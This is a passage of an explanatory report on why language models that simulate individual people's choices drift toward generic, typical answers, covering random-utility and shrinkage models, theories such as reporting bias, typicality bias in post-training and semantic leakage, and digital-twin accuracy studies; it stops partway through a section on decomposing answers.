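# Why language models that simulate human choices favour generic factors over individual preferences

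## What it means to simulate one person's choice

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions in the role of a person described to them. Researchers and companies use this ability to predict what people would buy, choose or say in a survey. A recurring fault is that the predictions tend to be close to what a typical person would answer, whoever is being described. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) had a GPT model state preferences among designs in the role of particular people, with their demographics, personalities and other known details in the prompt. It then had the model do the same for generic people with no features, and the two sets of preferences were remarkably similar. The model also gave many generic reasons for its answers, and sometimes praised the visibility of buttons that looked the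 same in every option.

Polling organisations have begun testing the method. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe a partnership with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, in which Gallup checks where simulated respondents predict real answers well and where they fall short. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the synthetic surveys in a Pew Research Center test misjudged the public mood, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

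Market researchers have made more practical use of simulations. The American pharmacy chain CVS Health (2026) tries out messages and services on simulated customers to decide what to test on real ones. According to Chain Drug Review's *CVS Health expands AI toolkit with generative patient simulations*, the simulations draw on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants and are meant to mirror specific people, whereas other models predict an average person. Simile supplies the technology, and its other clients include Deloitte and the finance app Wealthfront (The Next Web, 2026). Other users want only a ranking of products. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a project with Colgate-Palmolive in which a model wrote free-text reactions to personal-care products, and software converted each reaction into a rating by its similarity to reference statements. Across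 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the simulated rankings of purchase intent reached about 90 percent of the reliability with which people reproduce their own rankings.

Transport planners need to know how travellers will respond to a new line or a toll. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 predicted travel choices in a standard Swiss dataset about as accurately as conventional statistical models, without being trained on that dataset. A study of the same data a year later found that choices simulated without such training differed significantly from human behaviour. Software developers use simulated people as testers. Imperatrice (2026), in *Ces chercheurs ont créé 8,3 milliards d’humains virtuels pour tester des produits*, describes MatrAIx, a collection of 8.3 billion virtual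 profiles that a model can take on to try a chatbot, a website or an app. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which films or products a user sees, can also be tested with simulated users who click, skip or buy.

### How a simulation runs

The set-up is much the same in all these uses. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, break it into a persona, a situation and a list of possible actions. A persona is a description of a person that the researcher puts in the prompt, ranging from a few demographic facts to a long record of past answers. In one of their examples, the persona is a 26-year-old graduate student in a big city, the situation is a question about what matters most in choosing a job, and the possible actions are to choose salary, stability, personal interest or work-life balance.

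The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of the prompt, and software draws one of them as the answer. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always picks the most likely continuation, and at higher values it picks less likely ones more often. To see the spread of answers, a researcher therefore runs the same prompt many times. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rank 13 driving routes that differed in cost, travel time and the presence of trucks. Their prompt gave the traveller's sex, age, education and hourly wage, and the purpose of the trip. They collected 60 rankings for every combination of these facts at a temperature of 1.

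The kind of model also matters. A base model, such as the GPT-3 used in early simulation studies, has been trained only to predict text. Post-training then turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Dahiya (2026) argues in *Mind the Gaps* that post-training is partly why simulated people answer too much alike.

### Train or car: a worked example

To say that a simulator misses a person's preferences, one needs a way of writing preferences down. Economists and transport planners mostly use random-utility models, which treat a choice as partly a matter of chance. Each option has a utility, a score that sums its attributes (features such as price or travel time), each multiplied by a weight. A random term is added for everything the researcher has not observed, and the person takes the option with the highest total. Under a standard assumption about the shape of the random terms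 this becomes the logit model. If V is an option's utility without the random term, the probability that a person takes option *i* is

P(*i*) = exp(V*ᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(V*ⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the options on offer.

The following numbers are illustrative. A train takes 40 minutes and costs 4; a car takes 25 minutes and costs 9. The average traveller has a weight of −0.10 per minute and −0.20 per unit of cost. The utilities are then

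train: (−0.10 × 40) + (−0.20 × 4) = −4.8

car: (−0.10 × 25) + (−0.20 × 9) = −4.3

and the average person takes the car with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62. Now take someone who likes reading on trains, and let this liking add 1.5 to the train's utility. The train stands at −3.3, a full point ahead of the car, and this person takes it with probability 0.73. A simulator that applies the average weights predicts the car for the reader, since nothing in its calculation refers to reading. If it also gives the likelier option every time, it predicts the car for everybody.

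An attribute weight measures how much a change in one attribute changes the chance that a person picks an option. Adding ten minutes to the train journey would cut the average traveller's chance of taking it from 0.38 to 0.18. The ratio of the time weight to the cost weight is what planners call the value of travel time. In this example, the average traveller would give up half a unit of money to save a minute, or 30 units to save an hour. Yan and colleagues estimated this value for GPT-4o. It resembled the human value overall, but varied less with the traveller's circumstances, especially income, than it does among people.

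A generic factor is a consideration that the model gives similar weight for almost everyone it simulates. In the example, time and cost are generic factors. Including them is reasonable because they matter to nearly every traveller, and the simulator would do worse without them. Its faults are that it keeps their weights fixed and omits the 1.5.

People who write about this fault sometimes say that models rely on "salient" considerations. They mean considerations that are important to nearly everyone simulated, and this report uses the word in the same way. Salience theory, developed in economics by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, uses it for an attribute that draws attention because it stands out among the options on offer. In the example, the two prices differ proportionally more than the two travel times, so a traveller who fits that theory would give extra weight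 to cost. If the car trip's price fell to 5, cost would no longer stand out, but it would still be a generic factor for a simulator that gives everyone the same −0.20.

### Right on average, wrong about the person

Suppose that 25 of every 100 travellers are readers of this kind, and that the other 75 mildly dislike trains, which lowers the train's utility for them by 0.5. The two adjustments cancel out across the population, so the average weights stay the same. Readers take the car with probability 0.27 and the others with probability 0.73. Overall, about 62 of every 100 travellers take the car.

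If the car counts as 1 and the train as 0, the item mean, which is the average human answer to one question, is 0.62. A deviation is one person's answer minus the item mean, so a traveller who takes the train deviates by −0.62. Aggregate fidelity is agreement between simulated and human averages or distributions. Individual fidelity is agreement between the simulated answer and the answer of the person simulated. Four simulators of these 100 travellers show how much the two kinds of fidelity can differ.

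| Simulator (illustrative) | Simulated share taking the car (true share: 62%) | Simulated choices that match the traveller's own |
|---|---|---|
| Average weights, answer drawn by probability | 62% | 53% |
| Average weights, always the likelier option | 100% | 62% |
| Each person's own weights, answer drawn by probability | 62% | 61% |
| Each person's own weights, always the likelier option | 75% | 73% |

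The simulator in the top row gets the share of car users right but has no information about individuals, so it gives a reader and someone who hates trains the same chance of driving. It would be good enough for a planner who only needs to know how many parking spaces to build, but it wouldn't help a company decide which customers to offer a rail pass.

The right-hand column is less reliable than it looks. A simulator that always predicts "car" matches slightly more choices than one that draws each traveller's choice from exactly the right probabilities, because the traveller's actual choice on a given morning is also a random draw. Wang and colleagues prove that when researchers have recorded one answer per person, a score that counts matches can rank a worse model above a perfect one, and that the risk grows as human answers become less predictable. A match rate therefore means little until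 one compares it with the rate for a guess that ignores the person.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses shuffling to separate aggregate fidelity from individual fidelity. Shuffling the simulated answers to one question among the respondents leaves the average and spread unchanged but destroys individual fidelity, because each answer now belongs to somebody else. (The paper treats agreement on the average and agreement on the distribution as separate levels; aggregate fidelity here covers both.) It also reviews 77 papers on simulated respondents, 52 of which were empirical papers that applied the predictions. Of those 52, 35 checked only averages, 11 checked distributions, and 6 compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. None of the six reported how well the item mean alone would have done. Much of the published success of these simulators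 therefore is, or could be, the kind in the table's top row.

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which set the pattern for later studies, introduced "silicon samples", sets of simulated respondents that copy the make-up of a real survey sample. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, Argyle and colleagues wrote a short first-person backstory from the participant's own answers and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about whom this person voted for. The simulated Republican share of the two-party vote was 39.1 percent in 2012, against 40.4 percent in the survey. In 2016 it was 43.2 against 47.7, and in 2020 it was 47.2 against 41.2. They claimed that the simulation was faithful to groups, but wrote that this did not imply it could simulate a specific individual.

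The simulated votes also matched individual participants' votes well, agreeing in 85 to 89 percent of cases. But the backstories included party identification and political ideology, so GPT-3 could distinguish between participants by applying one rule to everyone, that people vote for their party. Agreement was 97 percent among strong partisans. Among pure independents, who have no party to which the rule could apply, it fell to 59, 62 and 53 percent in the three elections, where chance would give 50 percent. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents unusually hard to predict, so the drop is not entirely due to the model's limitations. It still suggests that the high overall agreement depended heavily on the prompt including each person's party.

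Later researchers took on the harder task directly with digital twins, models that each receive a persona built from one real person's data and answer as that person. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) built such agents from interviews with office workers and described them as "distribution-calibrated but identity-imprecise". The same phrase could also describe the table's top row.

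### Missing, unused or misused

When a simulator predicts that the reader will take the car, the error can arise at any of three points between the reader's preference and the simulator's answer.

The preference may be missing from the prompt. If the persona gives only the traveller's age, income and home town, the model can at best guess from these whether the traveller likes reading on trains. Missing information can also ruin predictions about groups. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports an example from the European Social Survey. Without a country label in the prompt, simulated country averages bore no relation to the real ones (a median correlation of −0.03). Adding the label raised the correlation to 0.52.

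A preference may also be stated in the persona but have no effect on the simulated answer. For example, the persona may say that this person reads on the train every morning, but the model would give the same answer without that sentence. One can check for this by deleting the sentence and running the simulation again.

The model may also misuse the preference, so that it changes the answer in the wrong way. The sentence about reading might add 4 to the train's utility where the true figure is 1.5, which would put the chance of taking the train at 0.97 and exaggerate a mild preference. It might also change something unrelated, for instance if the model treated readers as short of money and gave cost more weight. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) notes that Pew's synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. *When LLMs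 Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models against ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that their answers for particular groups were less accurate than the survey average applied to every group. Although the prompts described the group, on some questions the models erased real differences between groups, for instance in access to services, while they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race, so non-use and misuse can evidently occur in the same model.

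The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A longer persona may supply a missing preference, but it will do little if the model already has the preference and does not use it. If the model overreacts to the details it has, adding more could make its simulations worse. All three problems can produce the same low score for individual fidelity, and Ahn and colleagues say that one of their own comparisons cannot separate personas that lack the information from a model that fails to use it. The design study with the featureless people is ambiguous in the same way. Its detailed personas may have contained nothing relevant to taste in design, or they may have contained relevant details that had no effect. Misuse is the least likely explanation there, since misused details should have made the two sets of preferences differ more.

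## Theories of why models fall back on typical answers

At least five mechanisms could make a simulator predict that the train-loving reader will drive to work. One is statistical and would affect any careful predictor. The others involve the training text, the ratings and rewards used in post-training, and how a model links the words of a persona to those of a question. Several may operate at once, but they lead to different predictions about which models should show the fault and what should reduce it.

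### Prediction under uncertainty

Some retreat towards the average is simply good prediction. Suppose people rate how much they enjoy train travel from 0 to 10, the population mean is 6, and one traveller has given a single rating of 9. The 9 may reflect a lasting fondness for trains, or a pleasant journey that day. Iowa State University's *Stat 471/571*, a set of course notes, explains the problem through two extremes. If people differed only by chance, the overall average would be the best prediction for everyone. If there were no chance variation, the best prediction would be whatever the person scored before. Real data lie in between, and statisticians call the resulting pull towards the average shrinkage:

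estimate = population mean + [nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)] × (person's average − population mean)

Here n is the number of past ratings from this person, τ² is the variance of long-run average ratings across people, and σ² is the variance of one person's ratings around their long-run average. The fraction in square brackets ranges from 0, where the estimate ignores the person's past ratings, to 1, where it relies on them entirely.

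If τ² is 1 and σ² is 4, the estimate with no ratings is 6. A single rating of 9 gets a weight of 1/5, which raises the estimate to 6.6. Four ratings averaging 9 get a weight of 1/2 and raise it to 7.5, while 36 such ratings raise it to 8.7. Rodríguez notes in a statistics lecture that shrinkage is slight when there are many observations, when each is reliable, or when people differ greatly.

Moving the estimate toward the typical rating makes it more accurate. Across many travellers with one rating each, using that rating as the estimate of a traveller's true average gives an average squared error of 4. Giving everybody a 6 reduces the error to 1, and the formula reduces it to 0.8. A simulator that answered 9 for this traveller would look more personal, but applying the same approach to every traveller would be far less accurate than ignoring their individual ratings.

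Good estimates also necessarily vary less than people do. In this example, the estimates based on one rating have a standard deviation of about 0.45, against 2.2 for the ratings themselves, yet no formula could do better with the same information. The gap can also be large with real personas. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, 31 facts about each respondent accounted for only 19 percent of the variance in people's survey answers, so correct predictions of the expected answer would have had about a fifth of the human variance. The personas moved the two models' answers by 2.4 and 3.2 times that amount, so the models' errors did not come from a general failure to use the persona.

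This defence applies only to a simulator that gives its single best guess. A simulator that draws each answer at random, to stand in for one person's reply, should also reproduce the chance variation, and its answers should vary more when it knows little about the person. Similarly, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that models learn rare answers as well as common ones in pre-training, so they are not "the average of the internet". It attributes bland output to low temperature, post-training that favours generic phrasing, and uniform prompts.

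Comparing predicted deviations from an item's mean with actual ones shows whether a simulator falls back too far on typical answers. When it predicts answers 1 point above the mean for a group of people, their real answers should average 1 point above it. If they average 2 points above, the predictions were too close to the mean, and if they average half a point above, the predictions were too far from it.

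*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) suggests that models fall back on typical answers too much. Its explanation is that the personal data given to digital twins "probably" do not sufficiently offset the uniformity of the underlying language model. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) offers indirect support. Its method asks a model once for a starting estimate of a user's preferences, then updates the estimate by Bayes' rule as the user makes real choices. (The shrinkage formula follows from the same rule, as Breheny shows in a biostatistics course.) The paper compared this method with giving the model the past choices in the prompt and asking it to predict the next one. Across seven datasets on transport, vehicle purchases, consumer goods and finance, the direct predictions were never significantly better and were up to 18 percentage points less accurate. The models evidently didn't make full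 use of the past choices, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether they reacted too little or too much.

### What text records

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models learn human preferences only indirectly, through patterns in text, whereas people's choices also reflect their surroundings and personal experience. The theory built on this is that people often write about common, respectable reasons and seldom about private tastes. Someone who reviews a train service will probably mention the fare and the delays, but may never mention that the journey is their only quiet time to read a novel.

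Researchers have studied a related problem in detail, called reporting bias, in which people seldom write down what everyone knows. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two examples: writers rarely mention that grass is green, and news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) measured the effect by asking people what colours objects have and comparing their answers with the colours that texts mention. On most measures, the texts matched people's answers less well for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several.

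Reporting bias is well established for simple facts, but if writers leave out the ordinary and dwell on the unusual, a model that copied their texts should exaggerate eccentric tastes. The bias can explain typical answers only if people also censor their reasons differently from their facts, giving the reasons that readers will accept and leaving out those that seem trivial or embarrassing. That is plausible, but the colour studies do not test it.

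Very large models can also overcome some kinds of reporting bias without ever seeing an image, according to *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022), which asked models including PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models generalise beyond reporting bias to some extent, but still tend to reflect biases in their training text.

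Editing may also make text misleading. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) point out that blog posts, news articles and books go through rounds of editing that remove mistakes and faulty logic. A model trained on the edited text could overestimate how rationally people decide. They offer this as a possible cause but did not test it, which could be done by training one model on edited text and another on drafts.

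Language models can fail to use local tastes even when their training text contained them. In an experiment in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, models had to choose a calendar year that a person from the English city of Nottingham would also choose. They gave more weight to years of significant events in Nottingham when the prompt told them to consider culture, which shows that they had learned the local history from text but needed a prompt to apply it.

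### Typicality bias in preference data

Much post-training relies on human ratings. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model that predicts the ratings, and further training then pushes the language model towards responses with high predicted scores. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favour familiar text. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have met often, and judge easily processed statements to be truer and better. The paper calls the resulting tilt in the ratings typicality bias, and writes the reward for a response *y* to a given prompt as

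reward(*y*) = U(*y*) + α log p₀(*y*) + ε

U(*y*) is how well the response *y* does its job. p₀(*y*) is the probability the base model gives to the response, which serves as a measure of how familiar the text is. α is the weight raters give to familiarity, and ε is noise that is the same for every response to the prompt.

Training looks for new probabilities p(*y*) that earn a high average reward, and subtracts a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The quantity to maximise is

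Σ*ᵧ* p(*y*) × [reward(*y*) − β log(p(*y*) / p₀(*y*))]

Setting the derivative for each p(*y*) to zero, with the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

p(*y*) ∝ p₀(*y*) × exp(reward(*y*) / β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Now put in the reward. Its familiarity term becomes exp((α/β) log p₀(*y*)), which is p₀(*y*) raised to the power α/β. The noise cancels because it is the same for every response. That leaves

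p(*y*) ∝ p₀(*y*)^γ × exp(U(*y*) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If raters give any positive weight to familiarity, γ is greater than 1. When several responses are equally good, U(*y*) drops out, and training raises the base probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. *Verbalized Sampling* names social simulation as a case where such ties are common. For example, a rater has no grounds for marking either "train" or "car" as wrong.

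Suppose the base model gives the car its true share among all travellers, 0.62. With γ = 2 the probability becomes 0.62² / (0.62² + 0.38²), or about 0.73. With γ = 4 it is about 0.88, and as γ grows the model comes closer to predicting the car for everybody. Lowering the temperature has the same effect. The extreme result is called mode collapse, in which a model gives its most likely answer far more often than people do.

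The derivation is less useful for explaining differences between people. Suppose the base model correctly gives the car a probability of 0.27 for the train-loving readers and 0.73 for the other travellers. With γ = 2, these become 0.12 and 0.88, which widens the gap between the groups. A large γ erases the difference only when the base model favours the car for both groups, because it then pushes both probabilities towards certainty. Typicality bias could thus contribute to both the exaggerated and the erased group differences that Ratto found in survey simulations. It better explains why one persona gives the same answer on every run than why different personas give the same answer.

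As evidence that α is positive, the paper uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and measured how probable each response was under two base models. Raters tended to find the more probable response more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 using one model and 0.65 using the other. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in probability went from one standard deviation below average to one above. A second test, with five smaller base models and four preference datasets, found that the models gave the higher probability to the preferred response in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of those datasets, so that part of the test is weak evidence about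 human raters.

The tilt in the ratings is therefore fairly well supported, but its size in simulated choices is unknown. Part of the tilt may reflect clarity, since responses with equal correctness scores can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimate of α also uses the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the derivation uses that of the whole response, so putting 0.57 into the formula doesn't give γ. And the raters judged an assistant's replies, not simulated choices such as which train a commuter takes.

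Post-training can also narrow a model's output without any bias among raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites an investigation that traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research in which some model families lost most diversity while training on example responses, and others while training on preferences. Raters' preferences alone do not explain the losses that occurred before preference training.

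### Training for correct and helpful answers

Post-training also rewards models for being right. A good assistant recommends the gamble with the better expected payoff when a user asks which of two to take. If this habit carries over into role-play, the simulated person will make the choice that is easiest to defend, even when the real person would have chosen differently.

Liu, Geng and colleagues compared models with people on 9,831 problems such as "would you rather have $5 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $10?" When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a participant would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation fell to 0.28. The same model, trained on the same edited text, made both sets of predictions, so editing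 alone doesn't explain the difference well. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers became less rational and closer to the human data.

They also suggest that ratings could encourage the error, because people expect others to be more rational than they are and may reward a model for matching that expectation. In a separate task, GPT-4o and human participants judged how strongly each choice another person made revealed a liking for a particular item, and their judgements correlated at up to 0.97. GPT-4o thus agreed closely with people about how others decide, even though it mispredicted their decisions. That raters passed this view on to the model is a conjecture.

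The evidence on reasoning training is more direct. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared versions of open models with and without training for mathematical reasoning, and found that the training consistently made their choices between explicitly described gambles more rational. Its comparison of training stages suggests that this effect comes from the early training on example responses rather than the later preference or reinforcement stages. Written reasoning may also favour generic factors, because it is easier to weigh minutes against prices in writing than to weigh either against a fondness for novels, but this is an untested extension of the gambling results.

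Training for defensible answers should push a model's answers towards an ideal, even where the ideal is far from the average. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) asked models for a quantity's average value, its ideal value and a sample, and found that the samples often moved from the average towards the ideal. In the European survey data in *Answering the persona, not the person*, about 80 percent of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's said that they were "quite interested" in politics. Among the real respondents, 33 percent said so, and 55 percent were hardly interested or not at all. "Quite interested" was not the most common human answer, so neither shrinkage towards the true average nor a sharpening of the true distribution would produce this result. A pull towards a respectable ideal would, but so would training text written mostly by people who care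 about politics.

### Association in meaning

Language models also complete text by association, even when the association makes no sense as a prediction about a person. Given the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", GPT-4o continued with "school bus driver". Another continuation gave eucalyptus leaves as the favourite food of a man who likes koalas. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. They wrote 109 prompts containing a suggestive word and compared each continuation with that of a matching prompt without the word. If the word had no influence, the continuation of the suggestive prompt would be closer in meaning to the word than the other continuation about half the time. In all 13 models they tested, it was closer well over half the time.

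A model may rely on the details in a persona that are closest in meaning to the question. Suppose a traveller's persona says that she cares about the environment and reads every evening. A question about trains and cars is closer in meaning to the environment than to reading, so the model may base its choice on her concern for the environment and ignore her reading. It would then treat all environmentally minded personas in much the same way, making the environment a generic factor whether or not it affects how these people travel.

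*Answering the persona, not the person* calls this pattern semantic anchoring. Both models in the paper relied heavily on personal values whose wording was close to the question, while people's answers often depended more on their country, which has no obvious link in meaning to most of the questions. The paper describes the error using a distinction from the psychology of judgement between a cue's validity, which is how strongly it relates to people's real answers, and its utilisation, which is how much weight the judge gives it. A model that goes by resemblance will give too much weight to cues that only sound relevant and too little to valid cues that don't.

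Words in the options may also attract the model. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) tested sunscreen concepts and found that simulated customers' reasons often echoed the product description instead of the real respondent's reasons for accepting or rejecting the product. Association in meaning therefore explains errors that a retreat to the average cannot, especially those where one detail moves the answer too far. It does little to explain why a persona with no suggestive details still gets the same answer on every run.

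### What each theory predicts

Three comparisons help to tell these theories apart: base models with post-trained ones, thin personas with rich ones, and models before and after fine-tuning, which here means further training on real people's answers. The results so far on training stages are more complicated than a simple loss of variety. *SimBench* (2025) found that post-training improved simulations of questions on which people agree and worsened those on which they are divided. Gonen and colleagues found leakage in Llama base models and more in the versions trained to follow instructions. Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on survey answers moved the variety of a model's answers towards the human level, but this result measures the spread of answers, not how accurately the model simulates each person.

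| Theory | Base models | Richer personas | Fine-tuning on human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction under uncertainty | Best guesses stay near the average when the persona contains little; random draws still vary as much as people do | Predictions move away from the average as relevant facts are added, and irrelevant facts change nothing | Corrects excess retreat, but cannot supply preferences that the persona lacks |
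| What text records | The fault is already present | Help if they state the private taste outright; otherwise the model falls back on common reasons | Records of real choices reduce the fault; more edited text does not |
| Typicality bias in preference data | Answers vary more than after post-training | Can change the favoured answer, but each persona still gives it too often | Restores the variety of answers without necessarily improving the match to individuals |
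| Training for correct and helpful answers | Little drift towards the defensible choice; more after training for reasoning or helpfulness | The drift remains, in the same direction for most personas | Removes the drift if the data record what people did, not what they approve of |
| Association in meaning | Already present | Add more suggestive details, so some answers move too far while relevant facts that sound unrelated stay unused | Corrects the weights of cues if the data pair each person's details with that person's answers |

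## Simulated people compared with the real people they copy

The most direct way to test a digital twin is to ask it and the person it copies the same question. Reported results range from near-human accuracy to almost no improvement over a prompt with no information about the person. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the answers, and some from how closely the questions relate to the information in the persona.

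### Early results from interviews and long surveys

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults to talk for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interview began with each participant's life story, then covered work, family, race and other subjects, with follow-up questions based on their answers. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, completed a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers put each transcript into a prompt and had a model answer as that participant.

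People do not always repeat their answers, so the researchers compared the simulations' accuracy with the participants' own consistency. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that in the first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, the simulations reproduced participants' survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later.

Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues released in 2025, is based on a survey of more than 500 questions rather than an interview. Its 2,058 American participants spent about two and a half hours on personality scales, tests of cognitive ability, economic choices and classic experiments on biases in judgement. Digital twins, which are language models with these records in their prompts, scored 72 percent on held-back questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues,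 2025) reports that this was 88 percent of the accuracy with which participants repeated their own answers.

A guess that ignores the individual also does well on the scales behind both percentages. In a later version of their paper, Park and colleagues scored 150 survey questions. Guessing the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3 percent of the time, while participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time. The guess therefore reaches 75 percent of people's own consistency, and only scores above that level are informative. Ahn and colleagues rebuilt the accuracy measure for Twin-2K-500 and found that predicting the item mean for everyone reached 92.6 percent of retest accuracy, compared with 89.0 percent for the twins.

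### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. They preregistered 164 outcomes, publishing the list before they collected the data. The questions covered topics such as hiring by algorithm, sharing misinformation, privacy, luxury goods and job preferences. Many were new, so that a model could not just repeat results from its training text. Each participant's twin was GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

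The main accuracy score is

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale).

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones.

| What the prompt contains about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
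|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Full record of more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers already score 0.629, and most of the gain over them comes from a model that knows nothing about the participant. The full record adds 0.014 to that. Its lead over the demographic facts is small enough to be chance. (The model with no personal facts still has a correlation of 0.08 because participants saw different versions of some questions, which gave its answers a reason to vary.)

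Twins given a person's full record correlate clearly better with real answers than twins given only demographics. Correlation and accuracy can differ because correlation depends on the order of people's answers and ignores errors that are the same for everyone. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4 when asked how much they feel a lack of control. Twins given only demographics might both answer 3, while twins given full records might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is one point off, but only the second pair has the order right. On the real question about lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. A company could use such twins to choose the most likely buyers for an offer, but could not rely on them to predict whether a particular customer will buy.

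Correlation can also mislead when researchers calculate it across questions for each person, as Park and colleagues do. Some questions get higher answers than others from nearly everyone, and a simulator that has learned which ones will score well for every participant. In their personality test, simulations given only demographic facts correlated at 0.73 with people's five trait scores. Their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as giving everyone the sample mean.

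The mega-study's correlation of 0.20 across people is not unusual. Ahn and colleagues cite Stojanov, who found averages from 0.08 to 0.29 depending on the persona, and Steven Wang and co-authors, who found a median of 0.03. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro in place of GPT-4.1, but their best result, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero. The twins did relatively well on questions about personality, social conflict and dealings with technology, but worse on politics and on questions where one answer is more socially respectable than the others.

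The twins' mean also differed from the human mean, by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical outcome. This is roughly the error expected from estimating the human mean by asking ten real people.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five types. The type closest to favouring generic factors over individual preferences is insufficient individuation, in which twins differ too little from each other and from the underlying model. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins with full records differed by 0.175 from those of the same model given no personal facts, and by 0.252 from those of the people they copied.

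These distances show that the twins are not much like their originals, but they can't show that the twins underused their records. Real answers contain chance variation, which adds to their distance from any prediction. And with little information about a person, even an ideal predictor would shrink its predictions toward the typical answer, so they would often be closer to the featureless model's answers than to the person's.

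One criticism of twins is that they stereotype people by relying on demographics. Twins given full records produced answers only 0.132 away from those based on the 14 demographic facts. Some closeness is inevitable because the full record includes those facts. Better evidence of stereotyping is that adding hundreds of other answers to the record barely improved accuracy, although it did improve the ordering of people.

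Peng and colleagues use "representation bias" to mean that some people get more accurate twins than others. Accuracy was higher for participants with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. They suggest that these groups may be better represented in training text. The result for moderates may have a simpler explanation, because people with moderate views probably give more middling answers. A simulator that stays near the middle will be more accurate for them without modelling them any better.

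The ideological biases run in the same direction across unrelated studies. Compared with the people they copied, simulated twins were more likely to say that others are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care. They were also more comfortable with hiring by algorithm and found online advertising less intrusive. Individual preferences don't explain a shift that affects most participants in the same way. The shift looks more like a generic factor that the model adds to everyone, and it fits the theory that post-training pulls answers towards respectable ones.

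Finally, the twins were hyper-rational, meaning that they knew more and reasoned better than the people they copied. They gave nearly perfect answers to factual questions that many participants got wrong. Peng and colleagues also tested for the default effect, in which people tend to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. Its success there is therefore weak evidence that it can simulate people's habits.

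### Splitting an answer into its parts

Ahn and colleagues ask how much of a person's answer a twin could have predicted in the first place. They treat each answer as a sum:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

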